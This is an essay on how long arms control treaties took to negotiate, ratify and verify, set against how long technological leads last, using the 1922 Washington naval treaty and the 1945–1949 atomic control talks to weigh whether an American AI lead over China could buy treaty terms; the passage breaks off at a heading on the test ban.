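# How long arms control and technology treaties took to negotiate, compared with how long technological leads last

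## What is being compared: the stages of a treaty and the kinds of technological lead

Arms control and technology treaties limit what states build, test, sell or use. Some cover weapons, such as warships, nuclear missiles and poison gas. Others cover civilian products that do harm across borders, such as the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Usually one side has a technological lead during negotiations, and it may try to use that lead to get terms it likes.

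Some people now have the same hope for artificial intelligence (AI). American companies make the most capable AI systems, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, one of those American companies, describes a lead over China as a prerequisite for democracies to win "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. But treaties are slow. If a full settlement on AI takes four years and China matches each American advance within seven months, whether the United States can still trade its lead for terms depends on which stages of a treaty count toward its duration and on what counts as a lead.

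### The stages of a treaty

A treaty starts as a proposal, often long before anyone negotiates. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other specialists and reviewed the record of ten arms control treaties. His interviewees repeatedly brought up the work that preceded the first formal session. Government scientists had spent decades on ways to check compliance with a chemical weapons ban and a nuclear test ban before diplomats began negotiating either one. That work led to a treaty only once a deal was politically possible. Bennett chose his ten treaties partly for their success, so the pattern may not hold for proposals that failed.

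The next stage is a mandate, a decision that sends diplomats to negotiate. It may be a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly or an understanding between two leaders, and it can commit states to very little. The 2006 resolution that led to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, only called for states to explore the idea. Expert and working groups followed, and negotiations began in 2012.

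In formal talks, delegations bargain over a text. According to Bennett's interviewees, most of the progress comes in small groups, and everyone moves at the pace of the slowest participant. Bennett also found that shorter negotiations tended to succeed more often. He thinks this is mainly because a long negotiation leaves time for a government to fall, a delegation to change or the security situation to shift. That is plausible, but interviews cannot rule out the simpler explanation that talks go fast when the main powers already want the deal. One exception to the pattern is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took many years to negotiate and which Bennett considers perhaps the most successful arms control treaty in existence.

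Talks end when the negotiating states adopt the text, by consensus or by a vote. The wording is then settled, but the treaty's limits do not yet bind any state.

The legal effect of signing varies from treaty to treaty. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, distinguishes two kinds of signature. With a simple signature, a state announces that it intends to join later. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) bars it from doing anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. With a definitive signature, a state is bound without any later step. Negotiators rarely provide for this in modern multilateral treaties, but it is more common in treaties between two states, and an AI settlement might well start as one of those.

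Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty it has signed, usually after approval at home. How long it takes depends largely on domestic law. McGrath (2010), in *Typical process of international agreements being created & administered*, describes three ways the United States can join an agreement: with a two-thirds vote in the Senate, with a majority in both houses of Congress or, in limited circumstances, on the president's authority alone. President Obama used the third to join the Paris climate agreement in 2016.

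Entry into force is the date on which a treaty begins to bind its parties. The negotiators choose the condition for it, and their choice can shorten or lengthen the wait by years. Many multilateral treaties require a set number of ratifications and then a waiting period of thirty days to twelve months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors. Some of them have never ratified, so the treaty has never entered into force. The Montreal Protocol on ozone set a target date of 1 January 1989, on condition that at least eleven ratifying parties accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The parties met the condition, and the protocol entered into force on that date.

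Simple timelines tend to stop when a treaty enters into force, but the treaty may still lack working verification, which includes the inspections, sensors and declarations that parties use to check on one another. Bennett's interviewees described verification as perhaps the hardest element to negotiate and put in place, and it can take decades. Sometimes it starts before the treaty is in force, as with the test ban, whose network already monitors for nuclear explosions.

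Published figures for how long a treaty "took" cover different parts of this sequence. States adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, and it entered into force in December 2014, so counting to entry into force instead of adoption adds about 20 months.

| Measure | Stretch it covers | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Time from mandate to signature | Decision to pursue a treaty, until states sign | Between six and seven years |
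| Negotiation time | First formal talks on a text, until states sign | About one year |
| Ratification period | Signature, until entry into force | About a year and a half |
| Time from mandate to entry into force | Decision to pursue a treaty, until it binds its parties | About eight years |
| Time to working verification | First formal talks, until parties can check on one another | No figure: the treaty has no dedicated verification system |

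This treaty took one year to negotiate, or eight if preparation is included. Comparisons of treaties usually use negotiation time because formal talks and signatures have clear dates, but this makes treaties that needed long preparation look quicker than they were. If usable drafts and tested verification methods already exist when a state with a temporary lead decides to bargain, the shorter figure applies. Otherwise, the time needed is closer to the longer one.

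### Catch-up time and time in front

The length of a lead is also easy to misread, because it can be measured in two ways. Catch-up time is the time between the leader reaching a given capability and a rival reaching the same one. Time in front is how long one side stays ahead without interruption. Time in front can be long even when catch-up time is short, because the leader may keep making new advances while the rival matches earlier ones.

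An invented example shows how catch-up time differs from time in front. State A reaches a new level of AI capability every six months, and state B reaches each level exactly seven months after A. A reaches level 1 in month 0 and level 2 in month 6, so it has already moved on when B reaches level 1 in month 7. After four years, A is just reaching level 9, and B has been at level 7 for five months. Catch-up time has stayed at seven months throughout, but A has been in front for all four years and its time in front is still growing.

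A stays ahead because the interval between its advances is shorter than B's catch-up time. If that interval were nine months, B would draw level in month 7 and stay level until A advanced again in month 9. In general, if A advances every *g* months and B copies each advance after *c* months, A leads without a break as long as *g* is smaller than *c*. If A stops advancing, B draws level *c* months after A's last advance, however long A had led.

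This matters for any negotiation that includes a pause. If the leader halts development during the talks and the rival does not, the leader has at most its catch-up time to finish them, even if it is four years ahead.

Real leads are less regular than this, but the American lead in AI has roughly followed this pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

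### Which lead buys terms

The window of advantage is the period in which a leader can still use its lead to bargain for treaty terms. Its length depends on what the leader has to offer.

One kind of lead is a single decisive capability to which the leader can offer access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws. China Books Review's *Before parity*, a commentary written shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, proposed that Anthropic's engineers run Mythos over the code of an agreed list of important Chinese firms in return for Chinese restraint. According to the commentary, Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to replicate the model's abilities within six to twelve months. Counted from April 2026, the offer would lose its value between October 2026 and April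 2027.

Most of its value would be gone before then. The buyer gets a head start on its own efforts, so a buyer two months from catching up gets only two months of earlier access. Catch-up time is therefore an upper limit on the window for this kind of bargain, and the useful window is shorter. Other suppliers can shorten it further. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026, by Epoch AI's count, and a state that expects a free download soon will not concede much for early access.

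A general lead supports a different offer. The leader might promise a steady supply of advanced chips, promise access to each new generation of models, or offer to slow down. B may still want next year's model even if it has copied last year's. Time in front is therefore the relevant figure for this kind of bargain, and in the invented case A could still make its offer in year four.

Anthropic is describing a general lead. It attributes the American advantage to compute, the advanced chips on which developers train and run AI models, and argues that tighter export controls could widen a lead of at least several months to one of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic wants the wider margin. The size of a lead matters as well as its duration, since a side could stay two weeks ahead for a decade and gain very little. Anthropic also claims that talks with China on AI safety go best when the American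 advantage is large, but this claim calls for some caution because Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

*Before parity* takes the opposite view. It argues that, if the history of nuclear weapons is a guide, the United States and China cannot have a credible conversation about governance and control until Beijing has comparable capabilities, presumably because a government that is behind has good reason to refuse limits that would keep it there. Bennett found something similar in multilateral arms control, where a treaty has worse prospects if many states believe it lets technologically advanced states keep their lead. On this view, a leading state can get narrow swaps while it is ahead, but it can get a full settlement only once the lead has closed and it has no lead left to trade. Which view is right depends on whether a trailing state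 makes concessions in exchange for relief or holds out for parity, and that choice probably depends a good deal on how soon it expects to catch up.

### How much of the treaty must fit inside the window

Before its lead runs out, a leader only needs to reach the treaty stage at which the rival's behaviour changes.

Signatories may begin to comply with a treaty well before the law requires it, particularly when it limits something that others can see. The nuclear test ban is not in force, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since states adopted it in 1996. Bennett gives much of the credit to the treaty and its monitoring network, but some is due to other causes, since several nuclear powers had stopped testing before 1996. A test ban is suited to early compliance because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide and a government can stop testing without first letting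 an inspector in.

A cap on AI training would be much harder to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the draft because the parties would not trust one another. A data centre carrying out a forbidden training run might look much the same, from the street or from orbit, as one doing permitted work. Intelligence services would pick up something, and Bennett's interviewees pointed out that states with capable services never start from zero. But the confidence these services can offer may fall well short of what a government needs before it gives up a military or economic advantage. If neither side will stop until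 it can check on the other, the time to compare with the length of a lead includes the time needed to get verification working, and a lead that comfortably outlasts the talks may still end before then.

Between signature and entry into force, a state that signed because it was behind can catch up and then announce that it will not ratify, which ends its duty under Article 18. A leader that carries out its side of the bargain at signature, in return for limits that start only at entry into force, is exposed to this risk for the whole ratification period. Definitive signature would remove the risk if both governments could get approval at home beforehand. Provisional application, in which states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, reduces the risk but does not remove it, because under the rules described in the United Nations handbook a state can normally end the arrangement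 at any time by giving notice.

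## The Washington naval treaty of 1922: limits agreed in under three months

On 12 November 1921 the United States opened a conference in Washington on naval arms and the affairs of the Pacific. On 6 February 1922, 86 days later, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Five-Power Treaty, which limited their capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers by which navies then judged their relative strength. The treaty is a strong precedent for a government hoping to trade a temporary lead for terms, because the United States was about to outbuild every other navy and offered to stop. The treaty took another eighteen months to enter into force.

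| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First invitations to opening | July to 12 November 1921 | About four months |
| Opening to an agreed ratio | 12 November to 15 December 1921 | 33 days |
| Agreed ratio to signature | 15 December 1921 to 6 February 1922 | 53 days |
| Signature to entry into force | 6 February 1922 to 17 August 1923 | About 18 months |
| Time in force | 17 August 1923 to 31 December 1936 | Just over 13 years |

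### A lead that was still in the shipyards

Congress approved the American building programme in August 1916. Svonavec's *The "Little Navy" Faction in the House of Representatives* describes a three-year plan for nearly 200 ships at a cost of over $500 million, which passed despite opposition from a group of Democrats who wanted to spend the money at home. Sixteen of the ships were capital ships. Once the United States entered the First World War, its navy needed destroyers to fight submarines, so it delayed the capital ships, and by the autumn of 1921 the yards had completed one. The other fifteen were between 4 and 86 per cent complete, according to a chapter by the historian Thomas Buckley in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994).

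Britain and Japan both planned to respond to the American programme, which would otherwise have given the United States the most powerful battle fleet in the world. In an estimate Buckley gives for 1928, with all three programmes complete, the United States would have been slightly behind Britain, with 10 tons of capital ships for every 11 British tons and 9 Japanese.

It was also doubtful that Congress would pay, although the evidence is mixed. In February 1921 the House of Representatives voted money to continue the programme and rejected an amendment that would have withheld it until the president called a disarmament conference (*Naval Armaments*, a cable report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive). It rejected a similar amendment in April (*Naval Policy*, Papers Past). But Senator William Borah, who had backed the expansion in 1916, was now campaigning for a conference to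 cut naval spending, and Congress adopted his resolution by a large majority. When Elihu Root, an American delegate, asked whether Congress would fund the navy's plans for a large fleet and fortified Pacific bases, Senators Lodge and Underwood told him there was no chance (Markle 1985, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*). So Congress was still paying for the ships under construction, but nobody could count on it to finish them all and then buy the cruisers and bases they would need.

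President Harding still meant to use the programme as a threat. A month before the conference opened, he told a friendly journalist that if the other powers refused to agree and it came to a race, "the United States is going to go to it", according to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, an essay by the naval historian John Maurer in *The National Interest*.

### From the opening speech to the ratio

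Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by reading out a list of ships to scrap, when most delegates had expected a speech of welcome. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921) gives the plan in full. The United States would scrap fifteen old capital ships and all fifteen of its unfinished ones, on which it had already spent over $330 million. Britain would give up four very large planned ships and nineteen older ones. Japan would give up the *Mutsu*, one of the largest battleships afloat, along with six other new ships, ten old ones and eight that it had not yet begun. Nobody would build another capital ship for ten years. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped, leaving Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10.

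Hughes proposed to set each navy's share by its existing strength, counting ships under construction. The United States therefore received tonnage for unfinished ships, most of which it then scrapped, so the agreed terms reflected its expected lead. The treaty set the ratio at 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Compared with the estimate for 1928, the Americans gained a little on Britain and a great deal on Japan, which went from nine tenths of American strength to six tenths. The Americans also saved the cost of finishing most of the ships.

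Japan's navy wanted seven tenths of American tonnage. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief Japanese delegate, accepted six tenths in return for a freeze on fortifications in the western Pacific, including the American islands of Guam and the Philippines. Hughes could accept the freeze because he believed that Congress would never fund major bases there. It mattered much more to Japan, where, Katō had told the chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour, people were alarmed by rumours of vast American spending on those islands. Japan also kept the battleship *Mutsu*, and in exchange the United States and Britain got two new ships each. In a parallel treaty, Britain and Japan ended the alliance that had worried the Americans for years.

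### Why the bargaining went quickly

Only three navies mattered to the main bargain. Hughes left the French and Italian allowances for later and settled the ratio largely with Balfour and Katō.

The ships were also easy to count, because each battleship had a name and took years to build in a known yard. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) lists every capital ship that each party could keep, prescribes how to put the others beyond use, and requires notice of each replacement's size and the date when work on it begins. It provides for no inspectors. A count was enough to verify the bargain of 1921, but a ship's size and armour are easier to hide than its existence, and in the late 1930s Japan built its *Yamato*-class battleships in great secrecy.

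In the dispute over bases, the parties had no list to work from. On 15 December the three powers announced a freeze on fortifying outlying Pacific islands that exempted "the islands composing Japan proper", but they had not agreed which islands those were. Markle follows the argument over Amami-Oshima, Ogasawara and Okinawa until 30 January, so defining the phrase took longer than settling the ratio between the world's three largest navies. The final article names the islands.

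Hughes's detailed offer also saved time. He and a small group had prepared it in secret, and he had overruled his own admirals, who wanted twice Japan's strength. Hughes thought that if each country argued from what it needed, the needs would never stop growing. He based the limits on existing strength instead, which gave the delegates a figure to argue about from the first afternoon. The 86 days do not include this preparation, for which he had most of the summer and autumn.

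All three governments wanted to save money. According to The National Interest, the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915, to almost a third of national spending. "I am at my wit's end," Katō said of the cost. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, also feared that another naval race would end in war, as the one with Germany had in 1914.

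Hughes also had help from a codebreaking unit under Herbert Yardley, which was secretly reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. On 28 November it intercepted Japan's fallback positions: 70 per cent of American strength, then 65, then 60 with the *Mutsu* and some limit on Pacific defences. The last of these is very close to what the parties agreed. The U.S. Army holds that knowing Japan's lowest figure put the Americans in a powerful position. Markle is more doubtful, because Hughes had settled on his ratio before the conference and never moved from it, and because the American ambassador in Tokyo was sending him similar reports of Japanese flexibility. The intercepts probably made it easier for Hughes to wait, but they could not have been the reason Japan wanted a deal.

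### Eighteen months waiting for France

The treaty was to take effect only when all five parties had deposited their ratifications. The US Senate gave its consent on 29 March 1922, seven weeks after signature. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reports that Japan ratified on 5 August. After that, the other parties were mostly waiting for France.

The treaty gave France 175,000 tons of capital ships, a third of the American or British figure. In March 1923 the French deputy responsible for reporting on the treaty to the foreign affairs committee finally delivered his report. He complained that the treaty bound France for too long and allowed too little tonnage for the coasts of France and its colonies (Westcott, 1923, *Notes on International Affairs from February 23 to March 23*). He recommended ratification anyway, but the committee decided to hear from two former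 prime ministers first. By July Japan was ready to propose that the three main powers apply the treaty without France, according to the New Zealand newspaper *Press* (1923). The French Chamber of Deputies then approved the treaty by 460 votes to 106 (report in Papers Past), and it entered into force on 17 August.

Leaving France out of the main bargain shortened the talks but probably prolonged ratification. The United States did not risk disarming in the meantime. It announced that it would begin scrapping 24 ships only after the deposit ceremony, according to Papers Past's *Treaty in Force*.

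### Cruisers, London and the Japanese notice

Hughes had proposed tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, in roughly the same ratio. France would accept its small share of capital ships only if there were no numerical limits on these smaller ships, which it regarded as defensive. Buckley thinks Britain, which wanted more cruisers, would probably have blocked the limits if France had not. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and its guns to eight inches, but each navy could have as many as it liked, and a race to build cruisers followed.

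*The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State* records that in 1927 the United States invited the other four powers to negotiate limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The talks failed at Geneva that summer, and these classes were not limited until a conference in London that ran from January to April 1930. According to Aberystwyth University, the negotiators there took nearly two months to find a formula for Japan's demand for a higher ratio. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, also extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936. Negotiating everything that Hughes asked for in his opening speech therefore took more than eight years.

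The Washington treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. The preamble to a replacement treaty, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, names the United States, France and Britain but not Japan.

### How much the American lead explains

Britain led in ships afloat in 1921, and even after the first round of scrapping the treaty left it with 580,450 tons of capital ships to America's 500,650. The United States led in money and in the capacity to build, and Lloyd George told his colleagues that in a race Britain would be "up against the greatest resources in the world". The larger American fleet was only a prospect that depended on votes in Congress, but it was a bargaining asset because the other governments took it seriously. Katō warned Tokyo that if the conference failed,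 a race would leave Japan with less than the 60 per cent it was resisting. The main danger to Hughes's temporary advantage was probably that Congress would stop funding the ships and show the threat to be empty, rather than that Britain or Japan would catch up.

The same building programme had not led to an agreement in 1919. Lloyd George pressed for naval limits at the Paris peace conference that spring and threatened to withhold British support for the League of Nations, but the British and American governments could not agree on the relative size of their navies. A special mission to Washington later that year also failed. By 1921 both economies had slumped, Harding had replaced Woodrow Wilson, and Britain was willing to accept naval equality with the United States. Counting from the Paris talks, the treaty took nearly three years to sign and more than four to enter into force.

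The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz argues that the treaty may have been irrelevant, since domestic politics would have stopped the battleships anyway. Maurer, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, replies that the British government had reluctantly decided in the winter of 1920–21 to build against the United States and Japan if talks failed. That is good evidence that a race was possible. Still, Berkowitz's argument helps to explain the speed, because governments that can barely afford to compete mostly need a way to stop together. The London conference of 1930 also supports this explanation, since it took only about three months even though the United States had no half-built battle fleet to trade. It did, however, have the Washington formula to build on.

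The treaty's terms outlasted the building program that the United States had used to bargain for them. The United States destroyed eleven of its fifteen unfinished ships, by the U.S. Senate's count, completed two as battleships and turned two into aircraft carriers. The limits on capital ships stayed in force until the end of 1936. Meanwhile, Congress declined to fund all the ships the treaty allowed, and the freeze on bases gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. American industry was still much larger than Japan's when the limits lapsed, but Japan's naval leaders no longer wanted limits. Takahashi Korekiyo had welcomed the treaty as prime minister because it saved money, and as finance minister in the 1930s he was still opposing large increases in military spending. Rebel soldiers killed him in February 1936, ten months before the treaty expired.

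## International control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1949: a four-year monopoly and no agreement

In the summer of 1945 the United States had a finished atomic bomb and no other country did, whereas in 1921 it had bargained with battleships still under construction. The American monopoly lasted just over 49 months, from the first American atomic test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. A United Nations commission worked on international control of atomic energy for most of that time but never produced a plan that both the United States and the Soviet Union would accept.

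| Date | Months since first test | The weapon | The diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | 0 | First American test | |
| August 1945 | 1 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Stalin launches a crash programme | |
| 24 January 1946 | 6 | | General Assembly creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission |
| 17 March 1946 | 8 | | Acheson submits the Acheson–Lilienthal report |
| 14 and 19 June 1946 | 11 | | Baruch and Gromyko present rival plans |
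| 30 December 1946 | 17 | | Commission adopts a report based on Baruch's plan |
| End of 1947 | 29 | United States has 13 bombs | |
| 17 May 1948 | 34 | | Commission reports an impasse |
| 29 August 1949 | 49 | First Soviet test | |
| November 1949 | 52 | | General Assembly suspends the talks |

Setting up the commission was quick. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union accepted the idea at a conference in Moscow in December 1945, and the General Assembly approved it a month later without a dissenting vote. The United States got agreement that the commission would proceed by stages, so that Washington would not have to hand over secrets before controls existed. The Soviet Union got agreement that the commission would answer to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The stages and the veto later became two of the main obstacles to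 a treaty.

The Americans also needed a proposal. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, began work on 7 January 1946, and Acheson sent its *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* to the secretary of state ten weeks later (Acheson 1946, opening letter). Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the commission, presented a revised version on 14 June. More than a fifth of the monopoly had passed before formal talks began.

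### An authority that would own the mines

A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, drafted the report. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants started from the fact that most of the steps towards a nuclear power plant are also steps towards a bomb. If states ran their own plants and promised not to make weapons, an inspector would have to judge what each plant was for, and the consultants thought no inspectorate could do this reliably.

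The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the dangerous plants, and do its own research, including on weapons. States could do safer work under licence. A government that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it meant to do with the ore. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would hold most of them if the scheme collapsed. The report estimated that a state that seized a plant would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, and that other states could use that time to respond.

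The authority was to supply states with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon. This part of the plan rested on a mistake, because *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that such fuel is not technically possible.

### Who would give up what, and when

The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, because they thought a schedule would imply distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, argued that the United States had sent its army home while the Soviet Union had kept a large one, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted the stages spelled out to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The final report put a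 survey of raw materials first, left most of the later timetable to the negotiators, and set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

Baruch did not set one either. He was a 75-year-old financier whom President Truman had chosen largely because Congress trusted him. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to Australian ministers, quotes the order of steps in Baruch's speech. The parties would first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. Once they had done all this, the manufacture of bombs would stop, the United States would dispose of its existing bombs, and the authority would receive the full know-how.

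The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits in the first stage. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the United States could have collected that information and then abandoned the scheme, having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw the same problem at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that under the plan it would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Baruch gave neither a number of bombs nor a date, whereas Hughes had listed thirty American ships for scrapping in his opening speech at the naval conference.

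Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and a committee would work out how to check compliance. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Soviet negotiators conceded that there was no guarantee of a second agreement on control. Truman had no intention of accepting such terms, and told Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun until we are sure" that nobody else could arm against it.

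The Soviet position on inspection moved a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, historian David Holloway's Wilson Center essay on cables from Stalin's papers. Soviet diplomats later offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but they would not accept resident inspectors and said little about finding hidden plants. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". There was no movement on the order of disarmament. In 1947 the delegates could not even agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, since the Americans cared mostly about what would happen to the nuclear fuel inside it.

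### The veto

Baruch's main contribution was to add swift penalties for violators, possibly including war, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without asking the Council. They were probably right, but Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to drop the demand.

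On 30 December the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in the newspaper article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko still objected to the loss of the veto. The vote settled very little, because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whose history of the talks Wu draws on, thought Baruch's stand let the Soviet Union justify rejecting the plan by defending the United Nations' voting rules, while saying less about inspection. Bechhoefer also saw a missed opportunity in 1947, when a Soviet amendment would have let the control body make some decisions by majority vote. The Americans did not explore how far that offer went.

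### How long officials expected the monopoly to last

American estimates of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb varied widely. Most of those below come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Who | When | Expected time or date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and James Conant, president of Harvard | September 1944 | Three or four years |
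| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if built in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
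| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The CIA issued the last of these estimates five days before the Soviet test. Groves had access to more secrets than anyone else in the table, but his estimates were among the worst. He knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he did not think Soviet industry could build the plants. Gordin says the uranium shortage and the state of Soviet industry did slow the project. But Groves had not allowed for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished economy to put the bomb first.

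Evidence against the long estimates came in early 1947, when an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity was useful for extracting uranium metal, and Steury writes that the shipments implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union did not have the ore.

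Wu infers from how the talks went that the mistaken estimates encouraged American officials to think they could get international control on their own terms and could safely insist on those terms. Some direct evidence supports this. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, told Baruch's team that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy, and the notes of the meeting record an assumption that "they know nothing".

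Officials who expected a shorter American lead did not necessarily favor softer terms. Bush and Conant expected the lead to last three or four years, so they wanted international agreements early. But in Acheson's committee both argued for carrying out an agreement in stages that would protect the American position, and they were no more willing than Groves to give up the bomb first.

### The first bomb and the arsenal

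The Soviet Union took 49 months to match the United States in testing a working device, but the American lead in usable weapons lasted much longer. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949 (Zaidi and Dafoe). The Soviet Union did not hold its second test until September 1951, two years after its first. The United States also had long-range bombers and bases around the world, while the Soviet air force had shown its first three Tu-4s, copies of the American B-29, only in 1947. American intelligence had expected such a gap, estimating in 1946 that the Soviet Union would have its first bomb between 1950 and 1953 but no stockpile until 1956. The United States was also first to test a hydrogen bomb, in 1952.

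So the United States still had a lead after its monopoly ended, but it had lost the chance to negotiate while the Soviet Union had no bomb. The Baruch Plan depended on that chance, because it would have stopped the Soviet Union from ever building one.

The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. When the commission voted at the end of 1946, the United States had only a handful of bombs and had trouble assembling and delivering them. Some Americans still wanted to use them as a threat. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think such an ultimatum was never very likely, because the public was tired of war, American planners did not know where to aim, and an attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of western Europe.

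### Why there was no agreement

The commission split with 32 months of the monopoly left and declared an impasse with 15 months left, so a lack of time does not explain the failure well. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, offers that explanation, describing haggling that lasted until the Soviet test ended the chance of a deal. Another year of the same talks would hardly have helped, since neither side was moving on who should disarm first.

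Time would have mattered more if the parties had agreed. If they had all signed a treaty at the end of 1946 and ratification had taken 18 months, as it did for the Washington naval treaty, the new authority would have had 14 months before the Soviet test to hire staff, survey the world's uranium and take over the mines. It would have had longer if the Soviet Union had stopped work on its bomb when it signed.

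Other historians think Stalin would have refused any plan that kept him from having a bomb. He had launched his crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway reads the cables of late 1946 as an effort to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and doubts that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He was an interested party speaking forty years later, but his claim fits the date of the programme. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". They think any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its existence. But they also cite the historian Vladislav Zubok, who speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating had he died in the autumn of 1945.

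Joseph Lieberman, whose 1970 history Wu also uses, puts more of the blame on American diplomacy. The United States settled its approach with Britain and Canada before it went to Moscow, which could easily have looked like a conspiracy. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had suggested bringing the Soviet Union in as soon as possible after the war, but the administration did not follow his advice. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up on international control by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. So nobody knows how Stalin would have answered a better offer, such as a fixed date for ending American bomb production.

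The stronger argument is still that the Soviet Union would have refused, partly because of the American terms. The plan would have put Soviet uranium under international control at the beginning and American bombs at the end. Lieberman himself doubts that this could have appealed to a government that knew it could build a bomb in three or four years. Most American officials thought it would take longer, so they saw little harm in waiting for the Soviet Union to agree.

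## The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958 to 1970

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs, and their governments had stopped trying to put atomic energy under international ownership. They turned to two narrower goals. One was a ban on nuclear tests, to slow the development of new weapons and end the radioactive fallout that was alarming the public. The other was an agreement to keep more countries from getting the bomb. The first effort produced a treaty in 1963 and the second in 1968.

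### Ten days or five years

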